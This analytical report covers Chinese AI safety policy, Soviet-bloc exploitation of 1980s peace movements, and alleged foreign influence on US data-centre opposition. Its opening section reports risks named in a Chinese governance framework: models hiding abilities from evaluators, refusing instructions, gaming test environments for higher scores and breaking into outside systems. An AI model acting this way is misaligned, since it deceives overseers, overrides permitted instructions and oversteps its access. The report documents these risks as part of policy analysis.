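The government addresses catastrophic risks most directly in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. It released the first version in 2024 and the third on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface states that AI is beginning to accelerate its own improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether it will outrun human foresight and control. The risks the framework lists include models that hide their abilities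 from evaluators and refuse instructions. It promises work on common norms for catastrophic risks and calls for AI to stay under human control at all times.

One TC260 passage shows how evidence from abroad gets into Chinese policy. It describes models that exploited flaws in a test environment to improve their scores and broke into real outside systems. The passage names no company, but the description fits the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July. Chinese officials seem to have learned from an American accident within weeks, without needing a protest movement to bring it to their attention.

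The framework also calls innovation in AI the "first priority" and says regulators should leave room for trial and error. The Carnegie Endowment described the second version, from 2025, as a non-binding document that might preview later standards and regulations, and the third has the same status. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the Cyberspace Administration, admitted that regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and weak safeguards still had gaps (quoted in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state radio website 央广网). If regulators cannot yet test for these problems routinely, they would struggle to enforce limits on dangerous models even if such limits existed.

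People disagree about how seriously to take the official language. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, an article posted on the forum LessWrong, infers from China's emergency planning that officials think AI could plausibly cause mass casualties soon. It argues that a simple remedy would be to make every frontier company publish a safety plan and test new models for dangerous capabilities. But the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over human-level AI as only a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. The same newsletter reported that when lawmakers revised existing law in 2025 to mention AI, they added no binding duties for developers. Experts had drafted full AI laws by October 2026, but these drafts have no legal force.

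### What Chinese companies have done

Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, signed AI companies' pledges at the 2024 Seoul summit, which include publishing a plan for severe risks and not deploying a model whose risks the company cannot contain. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept these pledges, and that compliance was patchy elsewhere too. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, did not join a second round of Chinese commitments. The strongest Chinese risk plan comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which published a detailed process for managing frontier risks with the safety organisation Concordia AI, along with test results.

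In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of its new model GLM-5.3, the files that let anyone run and modify it. The company said the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and it restricted the most sensitive hacking features to vetted partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI thought this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed a release of weights for safety reasons (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). The delay appears to have been short, since a JPMorgan analysis that the Global Times quoted in mid-September listed GLM-5.3 among models free to download. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were released (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

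The episode resembles OpenAI's postponement of GPT-6.1 Astra, and the motives are as hard to separate. A company whose product can break into computers has commercial and legal reasons to be careful, and it is impossible to say whether officials advised the delay. Other companies have also taken precautions. According to headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, ByteDance has created a safety department and Moonshot has curbed the offensive hacking abilities of its Kimi models. Concordia AI, which monitors frontier models, found in May that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

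### The push for faster adoption

Chinese officials want AI adopted widely and quickly. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Two months later the Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan called for carrying out AI Plus in full and taking the lead in industrial applications of AI. They also call for better AI laws and ethical standards, but do not suggest that adoption should wait for them.

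These targets concern the use of AI more than frontier research. A factory doesn't need superintelligence to inspect its products, so Beijing could in principle limit the most dangerous research and still meet them. But the plan gives ministries, provinces and companies a numerical goal for adoption and no comparable goal for safety, and officials usually focus most on the targets their superiors measure.

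Xi's support for open models also conflicts, more directly, with efforts to control AI. In his July speech he urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but also warned that AI was advancing at a staggering speed. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) points out this tension. Once a company publishes a model's weights, no government can recall them. TC260 warns that users can strip out an open model's safeguards and that developers can't repair every copy.

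### The chip controls

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. According to AI Central, the Biden administration tightened the controls every year, and the Trump administration partly relaxed them in December 2025. Members of Congress have proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking technology in exported chips.

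These controls probably restrain Chinese frontier AI more than all of Beijing's safety rules do. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe an industry that is working around the shortage with its hardware and open models but still resents it. TC260 lists foreign export controls among the safety risks of AI, as a threat to the supply chain.

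Chip controls complicate the claim of one-sided constraint because they keep China from developing AI at full speed. But China did not choose this limit, so its slower pace doesn't show whether its leaders would hold back if they could buy all the chips they wanted. The shortage may even make restraint less attractive to them, because a government that already feels held back by a rival has more to lose from slowing further.

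Beijing has also moved to restrict exports of its own AI. From June 2026 the Ministry of Commerce led private talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models (Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*). By late October China had new export controls, though Concordia AI did not expect them to end open releases. Such controls may keep foreigners from using a powerful model, but they don't stop a Chinese company from building it.

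### How Beijing answered the slowdown calls

In his September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown and for continued American limits on chip sales to China. Chinese officials and state media responded much more to the chip limits than to the slowdown. The Global Times dismissed the essay in an editorial on 13 September. The next day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). He called for open and inclusive development and did not say whether AI companies should slow down.

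The experts Qi interviewed for the Global Times were more scornful. Li Yong, a researcher at a Chinese trade association, called the warnings about runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for American companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, of a research academy for international trade, blamed an American habit of assuming that other countries would behave as the United States does. None of the experts discussed whether the danger was real. The article presented safety to Chinese readers as a cover for protecting American business, which would make it harder for a Chinese scientist to back a slowdown without seeming to side with Washington.

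Yet officials were also publishing their own warnings. TC260 released its new framework on the day that Guo spoke, at the opening of an annual cybersecurity event. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reported that the minister of state security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. So the government shared much of the concern about AI risks while rejecting an American company's proposed response.

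On 24 September Xi told Trump at the White House that both countries could and should "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". Trump had written earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this to mean that he still opposed new guardrails. Judging by the day's public statements, the authoritarian leader was more open to limits. According to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), China's account of the meeting adds that the two governments could continue their dialogue on AI.

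Xi's remark used almost the same words as his July speech in Shanghai, which he gave two months before Amodei's essay, so it was not a concession to the American campaign. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations had also called for people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In the July speech Xi also urged countries to oppose "overstretching" the idea of national security in AI, a complaint aimed at the chip controls. Almost nobody opposes human control of AI, and Xi did not say what a company would have to stop doing to achieve it.

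### Whether Beijing would act faster than Washington

Collin Hogue-Spears discusses how fast China could act in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, an opinion article for Compliance Week. He argues that Beijing would need to add very little to control a model with exceptional hacking ability, because China already requires companies to register their services and submit to assessment before release. In June 2026 American officials had to improvise when such models appeared. No Chinese laboratory had released one when he wrote.

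The Chinese government has shown in other industries that it can restrain companies quickly. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects, which destroyed most of a large industry within months. No American president could have done either so quickly, and the companies had no realistic way to fight the decisions in court.

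But tutoring was an industry the leadership thought China could do without, while it regards AI as a source of national power. Regulators have backed down when restrictions threatened something they valued. In December 2023 they published draft limits on spending in online games, shares in the big games companies plunged, and the draft disappeared from the regulator's website about a month later. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reported that officials kept the ban on virtual partners for minors in the AI companion rules but dropped duties that industry would have found hard to meet. Lobbying by companies can evidently weaken rules in China, where citizens can't vote for stricter ones.

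China's pre-release security assessment also does not cover training or in-house use, where the most dangerous work would happen. Beijing could quickly extend the assessment to both, and it already has the agency to run it. It had not done so by early December 2026, although its standards committee had warned in September about AI that improves itself.

The evidence therefore supports Hogue-Spears on how quickly Beijing could act, but it does not show that Beijing intends to. Chinese leaders have not yet had to decide whether to stop a frontier model that their own experts consider dangerous but that might give China a lead. A serious accident at a Chinese company might force that decision. Advice from a scientist the leaders trust might also force it, though outsiders would probably learn of the advice only long afterwards.

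## How the Soviet bloc tried to use Western peace movements

Many of the Soviet bloc's files on the Western peace movements are now open, and they leave little doubt that Moscow tried to use them. It ordered campaigns, its allies paid some of the organisers, and communists influenced some of the slogans. There is much less evidence that Moscow created the protests or that its help changed a NATO decision.

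Party resolutions and intelligence files are the best source for what officials ordered, but officers had good reason to exaggerate their results to their superiors. Defectors and retired officers can fill some gaps, though their memories are harder to check. Their testimony matters most for the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, because most of the archive of its foreign intelligence service, the HVA, was lost by the end of 1990. Western intelligence assessments drew on secret reports and informed guesses, and some charges rested on rumour alone.

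### From the Politburo to the street

On 15 April 1980, four months after NATO's dual-track decision, the secretaries of the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved extra measures to rouse the Western public against the new missiles. Gorbachev, then the secretary for agriculture, was among them. The Politburo ratified the decision, and several organisations shared the work.

| Organisation | Role | Example |
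|---|---|---|
| International Department of the Central Committee | Guided foreign communist parties and front organisations | Its head, Boris Ponomarev, addressed a secret meeting of the parties' international secretaries in February 1980 |
| World Peace Council, based in Helsinki | Ran congresses and petitions through national committees | It claimed 500 million signatures for its 1950 appeal to ban the atom bomb |
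| Soviet Peace Committee and Soviet Peace Fund | Courted foreign activists and openly gave some groups money | A senior party official described the fund's support in an Austrian press interview |
| KGB, Stasi and allied services | Made secret payments, forged documents and cultivated activists | The KGB and Stasi agreed in 1973 to support each other's active measures |
| Western communist parties and friendship societies | Supplied organisers, printing and transport | West German communists helped run the Krefeld Appeal |

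The CIA's *Soviet Involvement in the West European Peace Movement*, an undated paper from the early 1980s, describes much of this division of labour. So does Romerstein's *The World Peace Council and Soviet "Active Measures"*, a hostile account by a congressional staff member. Süß and Selvage's *KGB/Stasi Cooperation* provides the agreement between the two secret services, taken from the Stasi's records. According to Maddrell's *Cooperation between the HVA and the KGB, 1951-89*, the annual plans for joint operations came out of meetings in Moscow, where the KGB had more say.

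*Spies and Peaceniks* (Černý and Suchý, 2020) uses Czechoslovak intelligence files to describe one such operation in Belgium. In May 1981, officers in Brussels reported that they had organised petitions against the missiles, with 30,000 signatures in Ghent and 25,000 in Liège, and had sent them to the Belgian foreign ministry, among others. They also said they had influenced trade unions and the Walloon Socialists, and took credit for a meeting at which the Spanish ambassador warned the prime minister, Wilfried Martens, that the missiles would endanger détente. They concluded that this work had made Belgium delay its final decision.

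These files are good evidence that the officers were working on the petitions, but much weaker evidence that they caused the delay. The Belgian cabinet was also divided and was watching the Netherlands closely. At a meeting in Prague in September 1984, Czechoslovak and Soviet officers admitted that they had trouble evaluating their operations, especially in the United States, where they often got no response.

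### The neutron bomb campaign

Communists had their greatest influence in 1977 and 1978, because few other people were still organising against nuclear weapons. The CIA's *Peace Movement* (1982), a secret memo to Reagan with a research paper attached, explains that communist parties had kept campaigning after the public lost interest, so they had experienced organisers ready to lead when the neutron bomb alarmed people. The agency thought that peace organisations in this period tended to be communist fronts or nearly so, but judged that the campaign got most of its money from fund-raising events and individual contributions.

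The CIA estimated that it would cost the American government more than $100 million to duplicate the Soviet campaign. Some later accounts misreported this as the amount Moscow had spent. The estimate does not show how much money reached protesters.

The campaign probably mattered most for what Soviet leaders learned from it. Wettig, in *Die letzte sowjetische Offensive im Kalten Krieg*, argues that Carter's retreat seemed to prove that the West would give way under public pressure. The CIA noticed that many of the methods used against the Euromissiles were adapted from those that had worked in 1977 and 1978. Soviet leaders may have given protest too much credit, since Carter's own reluctance also contributed a good deal to his decision.

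### The Krefeld Appeal

On 16 November 1980, activists meeting in the West German city of Krefeld called on their government to withdraw its consent to the Pershing II and cruise missiles. The appeal did not call on Moscow to remove its SS-20s. Its organisers eventually claimed more than four million signatures.

The archival evidence of Soviet-bloc funding and direction is strongest for the German Peace Union, one of the organisations behind the appeal. West German communists and envoys of East Germany's ruling party founded it in 1960 as a supposedly independent party, and the East Germans financed and controlled it. Wettig, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, also found that the Soviet party gave the union's representatives precise instructions.

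The evidence about Josef Weber, a leading organiser of the appeal, is weaker. Wettig thinks that Weber probably had a direct line to Moscow and ran the appeal from behind the scenes. He infers this from Weber's authority among communists, his control over their resources and the Order of Lenin he later received. The medal shows that Moscow was grateful to Weber, but not who gave him orders or how often.

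The number of signatures is doubtful too. Weber kept the lists in his office and let nobody inspect them, and when the leader of an organisation signed, the organisers seem to have counted all its members as signatories.

Wettig describes how a communist minority could influence a broad coalition. Communist officials insisted that the groups campaign only on what they all accepted, so the communists could block criticism of the Soviet SS-20 missiles by refusing to agree to it. They also had money and services to offer protesters who had little organisation of their own. Wettig concludes that communists never dominated the protest groups, but that they influenced some crucial choices and marginalised the activists who wanted to work with dissidents in the East.

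The coalition did not always follow the communists. Udo Baron, a historian who stresses communist infiltration, concluded from party and committee files that the West German Communist Party could not force its policies on the peace movement. Only a minority of the almost 700 groups that supported the October 1981 demonstration in Bonn had links to the party. Two of the appeal's best-known backers, the Green politician Petra Kelly and the former general Gert Bastian, left the initiative in January 1984. But Bastian denied that communists had controlled it and wanted to keep working with them.

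### Generals for Peace

Bastian also belonged to Generals for Peace, a group of retired senior officers from NATO countries, formed in 1981. The group was useful to Moscow because its members could criticise NATO strategy without seeming ignorant of military matters. Gerhard Kade, a West German academic with contacts in the Stasi and the KGB, organised it. Markus Wolf, who ran the HVA, later wrote that his service had supported the group.

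Wolf was in a position to know, but this is a retired spymaster's testimony, and it is hard to check because most HVA files are lost. Secret support also does not mean that the generals knew about it or changed their opinions because of it.

Czechoslovak files reveal more about one member, the French vice admiral Antoine Sanguinetti. In 1981, the officers in Brussels claimed to have influenced him to hold a press conference against the missiles. Černý and Suchý note that he had called for Europe to disengage from NATO at least four years earlier, so the officers did not give him his views, though they may have found him an audience.

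Some serving generals were worried as well. Wolfgang Altenburg, an important advocate of NATO's decision who later became West Germany's highest-ranking soldier, said in 1981 that he often felt sick and depressed. Nehring and Ziemann (2012) quote him in *Do all paths lead to Moscow?* to warn against treating the fears of peace activists, or of former generals such as Bastian, as the product of communist propaganda.

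### The dispute among historians

Wettig describes the West German campaign as part of a Soviet offensive that went back to a 1969 conference of communist parties. He argues that Moscow had long planned to weaken Western governments by mobilising their citizens, and that the dual-track decision finally gave it a slogan that worked. Boyens (1995) makes the harsher claim in *Geteilter Friede* that the Communist Party largely infiltrated the West German movement and that the movement had communist funding.

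Nehring and Ziemann do not dispute what Wettig found in the archives. They object to the conclusion that Moscow steered the movement, and they offer four main arguments against it:

- The movement began too early. Protests against nuclear power had drawn national attention in the mid-1970s, and the Protestant group Living Without Armaments started work in 1976.
- The protesters had many reasons to join. Some thought the arms race wasted money that poor countries needed, others wanted to end the division of Europe, and many Christians feared that humanity would destroy itself.
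- The movement was too large. In surveys, 2.7 percent of West German adults called themselves active participants and 45 percent potential ones. In the German version of the article, *Führen alle Wege nach Moskau?* (2011), they call it self-evident that propaganda directed from Moscow could not simply shape how millions of people saw the world.
- Soviet efforts had not changed enough to explain the result. Moscow and East Berlin had tried to influence West German politics since 1949, yet the protesters of the 1950s had kept communists at a distance.

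The last argument is the most persuasive. If the Soviet effort was roughly constant, something else must explain why people who disliked East German communism were willing to march beside communists in 1981. Nehring and Ziemann think many activists did so deliberately, to overcome the Cold War inside their own country. Their argument would be weaker if Moscow had greatly increased its spending after 1979, and the archives do show more directives after that year.

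Nehring and Ziemann sometimes attack a stronger claim than Wettig makes. They themselves note that the English version of his article says communists never controlled the movement as a whole. Wettig replied in *Der Kreml und die Friedensbewegung Anfang der achtziger Jahre* (2012) that the motives of most protesters do not settle the matter, because a movement can serve a foreign government's aims without meaning to. He judges the movement by how far it let the Soviet Union exploit it.

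Soviet influence is hard to separate from coincidence, because protesters in West Germany would have concentrated on the American missiles in any case, since those were the ones their own parliament could refuse. The Dutch Interchurch Peace Council (IKV) was independent of Moscow and also campaigned mainly against NATO's missiles. Communist influence better explains why particular documents, such as the Krefeld Appeal, left out the Soviet SS-20s entirely.

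Wettig supports his case by pointing to Italy and France, which he says stayed calm because their communist parties, which had serious differences with Moscow, did not support the protests with money and organisers. But the marches in Rome were among the largest in Western Europe, and the CIA described the Italian Communist Party as the main force in Italy's movement. The CIA thought the party was acting mostly for domestic reasons, since it had condemned Soviet policy in Afghanistan and Poland. France is a poor comparison because NATO was not going to station any of the missiles there.

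### What the CIA and the FBI concluded

The CIA and the FBI, which had little reason to play down Soviet influence, mostly judged it secondary. The CIA thought strong antinuclear movements would probably have developed without Soviet or communist involvement in every Western European host country, except possibly Italy. It believed non-communist organisations paid for most of the larger rallies. Losing Moscow's money would not have changed the level of protest much, and communists' share of the movement was shrinking as more people joined.

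The agency's director sent these findings to Reagan on 16 November 1982, with a covering memo meant to help him answer questions about communist support for the peace movement, which a reporter had raised with him days earlier. The memo listed intelligence reports that the KGB had told its officers in March 1982 to collect information on the movement's leaders, slogans and plans, and to persuade participants in that June's New York demonstration to adopt slogans blaming only the United States for the arms race. These reports were evidence that the KGB was trying to influence the movement, but the attached research paper offered little support for saying that Soviet agents had instigated it.

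The FBI reached a similar view of the American movement. Time's *The KGB*, a report from early 1983, cites a bureau official named O'Malley, who said KGB officers were telling their contacts to pay serious attention to the movement. The US Peace Council, a communist front, helped organise the New York protest and reportedly tried to steer criticism away from the Soviet Union. But O'Malley said the KGB had not so far manipulated the movement "significantly". This assessment is stronger than a mere absence of evidence because the investigators knew about the attempts, though it covers only the period up to about 1982.

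Soviet organisations were still trying to use the Western peace movement in the summer of 1986, when Americans and Soviet guests took an eight-day steamboat trip down the Mississippi. The trip produced a "Peoples Peace Appeal" calling for a verifiable test ban and a nuclear freeze. The organisers said the passengers had written it on board, but according to the US State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987), several people, including a retired Soviet general, had drafted it in Moscow months before. A Soviet-backed friendship society claimed more than 200,000 signatures by February 1987. The American freeze campaign had won far more support with much the same demand.

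Secret methods could also backfire. Danish intelligence watched the writer Arne Petersen meet KGB officers, who promised to help pay for newspaper advertisements, signed by Danish artists, calling for a nuclear-free Scandinavia. The CIA reported that the affair brought the Soviets heavy public criticism and led non-communists to resign from the peace group involved. The evidence of KGB involvement is better than most because it came from surveillance that the Danish justice ministry described publicly. By contrast, Time reported only rumours that East German money had reached West German peace groups and that leaflets had come from Soviet printers.

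Forgeries had the same drawback. In November 1981 a Norwegian newspaper cited a document that supposedly proved American plans to use nuclear weapons against Norway. The document was the latest rewrite of a NATO paper stolen twenty years earlier. Two former Stasi disinformation officers later described a joint operation with the KGB, code-named "Tsunami", that spread real and forged documents about American plans for nuclear war for almost ten years. The forgers were often adding to a fear that Reagan's officials had already created by talking about limited nuclear war.

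### Groups that criticised both blocs

Larger and more credible peace groups were less willing to repeat the Soviet position. In May 1982 an IKV official went to a religious peace congress in Moscow, intending to raise Soviet weapons and human rights in Eastern Europe. When the organisers refused to let him speak, he walked out and made his points to Western reporters. The IKV also supported Solidarity in Poland and the Czechoslovak dissident group Charter 77, which annoyed other parts of the peace movement.

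In May 1983 Petra Kelly and other Green members of the West German Bundestag unfurled banners on East Berlin's Alexanderplatz, one calling for disarmament in East and West. Police confiscated the banners and sent the group back to West Berlin. The East German leader, Erich Honecker, then publicly apologised for how the police had treated members of parliament. That October, Greens held up placards on Red Square.

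The Czechoslovak government ran into similar trouble when it held a peace congress in Prague in June 1983 to show that the Soviet bloc stood for peace. The congress drew 3,625 participants from 132 countries, and the government raised 65 million crowns from its citizens, mostly through forced donations. The dissident group Charter 77 asked to take part, but the authorities refused. Some delegates read out its message anyway, and others, including women from the protest camp at the Greenham Common air base in England, went to meet the dissidents. The secret police broke up the meeting and attacked foreign reporters, which gave Western newspapers a story about repression.

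A majority in Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament declined to seek contact with independent groups in Eastern Europe. Nehring and Ziemann attribute this to the campaign's traditional Marxists and Communist Party members, and conclude that communists had much more influence in Britain than in West Germany. The CIA nevertheless did not consider the campaign communist-dominated.

Soviet officials thus had to choose between obedient front organisations that few people trusted and popular groups that also criticised Moscow. The popular groups could still help Moscow. The CIA judged that even the non-aligned groups threatened Western interests far more than Soviet ones, because nearly all of them were mainly trying to stop NATO's missiles. Moscow would have gained more from their success than it lost from their criticism. Exposing every Soviet agent would not have removed this danger, because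 the protest was independent.

### Did Soviet faith in protest delay a bargain?

The campaign failed in its main aim when the first missiles arrived in November 1983. The KGB told Soviet leaders that it deserved credit for the West German Social Democrats' vote against deployment that month, but Maddrell finds this implausible. He sees no adequate evidence that East German influence operations changed West Germany's political course. Such operations could start scandals and aggravate quarrels, but educated voters and wary journalists made larger changes difficult. So an open society gave foreign agents easy access but also helped reporters and rivals expose them.

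The KGB's exaggerations may have harmed Moscow's diplomacy. Wettig argues that Soviet leaders saw no need to make concessions because they expected protesters to stop the missiles. Schmidt badly wanted a deal that would make deployment unnecessary and help him hold his party together, but the Kremlin did not help him because it thought "peace forces" would succeed him if he fell. Wettig writes that Moscow still counted on domestic resistance to prevent deployment even after Kohl had replaced Schmidt and won the March 1983 election.

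Soviet leaders disagreed about whether the peace movement would prevent deployment in West Germany. The defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, doubted it in June 1982, as did Yuri Andropov, the former KGB chairman who now led the country, in January 1983. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, still believed it in April 1983. Yet the doubters did not push through an offer that Washington would accept, evidently because they had other reasons to hold out, above all their wish to keep the SS-20s.

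In July 1982 the chief American and Soviet negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out an informal compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva. It would have left the Soviet Union with fewer SS-20s and NATO with some cruise missiles but no Pershing IIs. Both governments rejected it. Historians still disagree about which was more to blame, but because the United States also refused, Soviet hopes for the protests cannot alone explain why the talks failed.

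While Soviet leaders expected NATO to give up its missiles without compensation, they had little reason to trade away their own, and waiting seemed less risky than it was. By the time they learned otherwise, Helmut Schmidt was out of office and the first NATO missiles had arrived.

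## Whether foreign states are using opposition to AI in the United States

People working for Chinese government clients probably tried to inflame American opposition to data centres, but their posts reached almost nobody. Chinese state media have openly pushed a similar message. An American businessman in Shanghai has given large sums to groups that oppose data centres and often side with Beijing, though nobody has publicly proved that the Chinese government directs him. Very little of the evidence concerns AI safety advocates.

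People who make public accusations often don't separate the questions of whether a foreign state acted, whether it paid or directed Americans, and whether it changed a decision. Historians can now read the Soviet bloc's orders from the 1980s, but nobody outside the Chinese government has access to their modern equivalents. The evidence comes instead from companies that monitor online accounts, from tax filings, and from think tanks with strong views on data centres.

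### Two groups of ChatGPT accounts

On 10 June 2026 OpenAI disclosed in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably run from China. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there, so the users disguised their location with VPNs. They wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese.

The first group asked for short comments, written as if by ordinary Americans, complaining that data centres and AI were raising their electricity bills. Its users also asked for comic strips about rising prices at a grid operator's capacity auction, where the operator pays power companies to be available during peak demand. They took the facts from a real regional newspaper. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the results next to links to genuine news stories.

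These users asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that described how to create believable personas on Facebook, keep backup accounts and avoid detection. OpenAI concluded that they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company whose clients were provincial governments. They had also asked for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, which suggests they were more likely a contractor doing general work for the state than one with a special interest in American AI.

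The second group wrote mainly about tariffs and American technology policy. Its users wanted cartoons that showed Trump but never Xi, and one called his accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. Their other prompts, about protests, petitions and crowds in Shanghai, resembled police work, but OpenAI could not identify their employer. Their X accounts also interacted with a network that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

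OpenAI placed the activity in Category One of the Breakout Scale, the lowest of six categories. Ben Nimmo, who now leads OpenAI's threat investigations, devised the scale to measure how far an operation spreads. A Category One operation stays within one small community on one platform. Operations in higher categories reach other platforms, news outlets or celebrities, and those in the highest provoke a government response or a call for violence. Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no reaction. *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR article (Brumfiel, 2026), reports that Nimmo told reporters, "The debate existed already."

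OpenAI needs data centres and would benefit if people thought its opponents were serving China, which makes its finding that the posts failed more credible than a similar finding from a neutral company. Outsiders can't check its evidence about where the users were or whom they worked for. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, doubts that Beijing would use an American company's chatbot for a serious covert operation, but a careless provincial contractor could still be working for the state. The disclosure is therefore decent evidence that Chinese local officials paid for some of this activity, but weak evidence that China's leaders ordered a campaign.

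OpenAI found an attempt to influence the American debate over AI but no sign that it had worked. In *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, Rosen nevertheless cites these findings as proof that an "extraordinarily influential force" had entered the debate.

### What state media published

Chinese state outlets have criticised American data centres under their own names. In October 2025 the broadcaster CGTN blamed them for a "major spike in energy prices" in several regions. In March 2026 China Daily said in a headline that the AI boom was sending American electricity bills "skyrocketing". The Bitcoin Policy Institute, an American think tank that campaigns for building more computing infrastructure, collected these examples in *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). The institute also pointed out that the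 Chinese state pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centre operators. That makes it hard to believe Beijing objects to data centres on principle.

Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, found about 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June 2026, a small fraction of those countries' AI coverage. The Chinese examples it found were mostly published openly, and much of the material seemed to be boasting to readers at home. Russia did more in secret, and a network known as Storm-1516 published two fake stories about data centres in Armenia.

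In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Richards (2026) found that nearly all of Alethea's examples were translations or reposts of American work. Russian accounts reused thermal images that the US broadcaster PBS had aired, and Chinese outlets repeated reporting on electricity bills from Reuters and the New York Times. Alethea told Richards that its analysis did not try to measure impact and that "to suggest so would be dishonest". The company also argued that foreign actors often don't need to invent falsehoods. Alethea is right that accurate news can serve a rival's purposes, but Americans who had already seen the story on PBS learned little from a Russian repost.

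Opinion did change very quickly. In August 2025 a poll by the news site Heatmap found registered voters evenly split on having a data centre nearby, and by May 2026 opposition had reached 71 percent. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (2026), the blogger Andy Masley, who disagrees with most of the protesters' environmental arguments, looks for a domestic cause. He notes that Google searches for "AI water" first jumped in May 2025, when Bloomberg and the New York Times ran prominent articles on the subject. The timing doesn't prove that the articles caused the alarm, but far more Americans read them than China Daily.

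### Neville Roy Singham and the Party for Socialism and Liberation

The strongest claim that a foreign state paid Americans concerns Neville Roy Singham, an American who sold his software company in 2017 for a reported $785 million and now lives in Shanghai. He and entities he controls moved about $278 million to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023, according to a Fox News review of tax filings. The nonprofits include CodePink, an anti-war group that his wife co-founded, and Tricontinental, a think tank. In 2023 the New York Times found that he "works closely with the Chinese government media machine". Singham says he does not work at the direction of the Chinese Communist Party, according to The Washington Times (2026).

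Nobody has established that the money came from the Chinese government, and Singham's own fortune could have covered the donations. The Bitcoin Policy Institute writes that payments to a related network in India were "judicially identified" as coming from the Chinese government, but its source is a chargesheet, which lists the Delhi police's accusations.

Singham's groups have campaigned against American AI. Tricontinental has criticised American chip controls since 2021, and in January 2026 CodePink denounced two Meta data centres as part of a "new Cold War on China". Masley accepts that the network is aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, but he found little sign that many people read these articles. The network published nearly all its material on data centres after local opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects.

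The institute's second report, published in June 2026, examined the Party for Socialism and Liberation (PSL), a small American Marxist party whose presidential candidate won about 168,000 votes in 2024. The party's leaders overlap heavily with the managers of Singham's nonprofits. An article posted by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) claims that, according to the institute, Singham is funnelling millions of dollars to the party. Masley read the same research and says it does not find this. The research relies on a former ally of Singham's, who says the party controls two of the nonprofits. The party was founded in 2004, well before Singham built his network, so his money may have strengthened an existing group without creating it.

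### How the institute reached $23.6 billion

The Bitcoin Policy Institute credits the PSL with helping to block, delay or shrink $23.6 billion of data centre projects. It documented 21 local campaigns in 14 states that the party had joined. Its companion page, *Foreign Influence in the Campaign Against American AI*, shows that the total is the full announced value of five projects:

| Project | Value | What happened | The PSL's part |
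|---|---|---|---|
| DeForest, Wisconsin | $12 billion | The developer withdrew after the village called the project "not feasible" | Supported a residents' group |
| Prince George's County, Maryland | $5 billion | The county paused permits and later passed a two-year moratorium | Led the campaign |
| Tucson, Arizona | $3.6 billion | The city refused to annex the site, and the project moved to county land | Worked with a local coalition and another socialist group |
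| Chandler, Arizona | $2 billion | The council rejected the rezoning 7–0 | Two chapters brought people to city hall |
| Franklin Township, Indiana | $1 billion | Google withdrew minutes before a vote it was going to lose | Publicised a campaign that residents led |

The institute counts each project in full whether the party led the opposition or joined it. Residents' groups led the campaigns in DeForest and Franklin Township, whose projects make up 55 percent of the total. In DeForest, journalists at Wisconsin Watch had also exposed the secrecy agreements behind the deal. The Tucson project is going ahead on its new site, according to Masley, so the party at most helped delay it.

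The institute calls its figure conservative because it leaves out projects with undisclosed values. But it chose the campaigns because the PSL took part in them, so they can't show whether opponents do better with the party than without it. Even $23.6 billion is only about 8 percent of the value of the projects that opponents blocked or delayed nationwide from January 2025 to March 2026.

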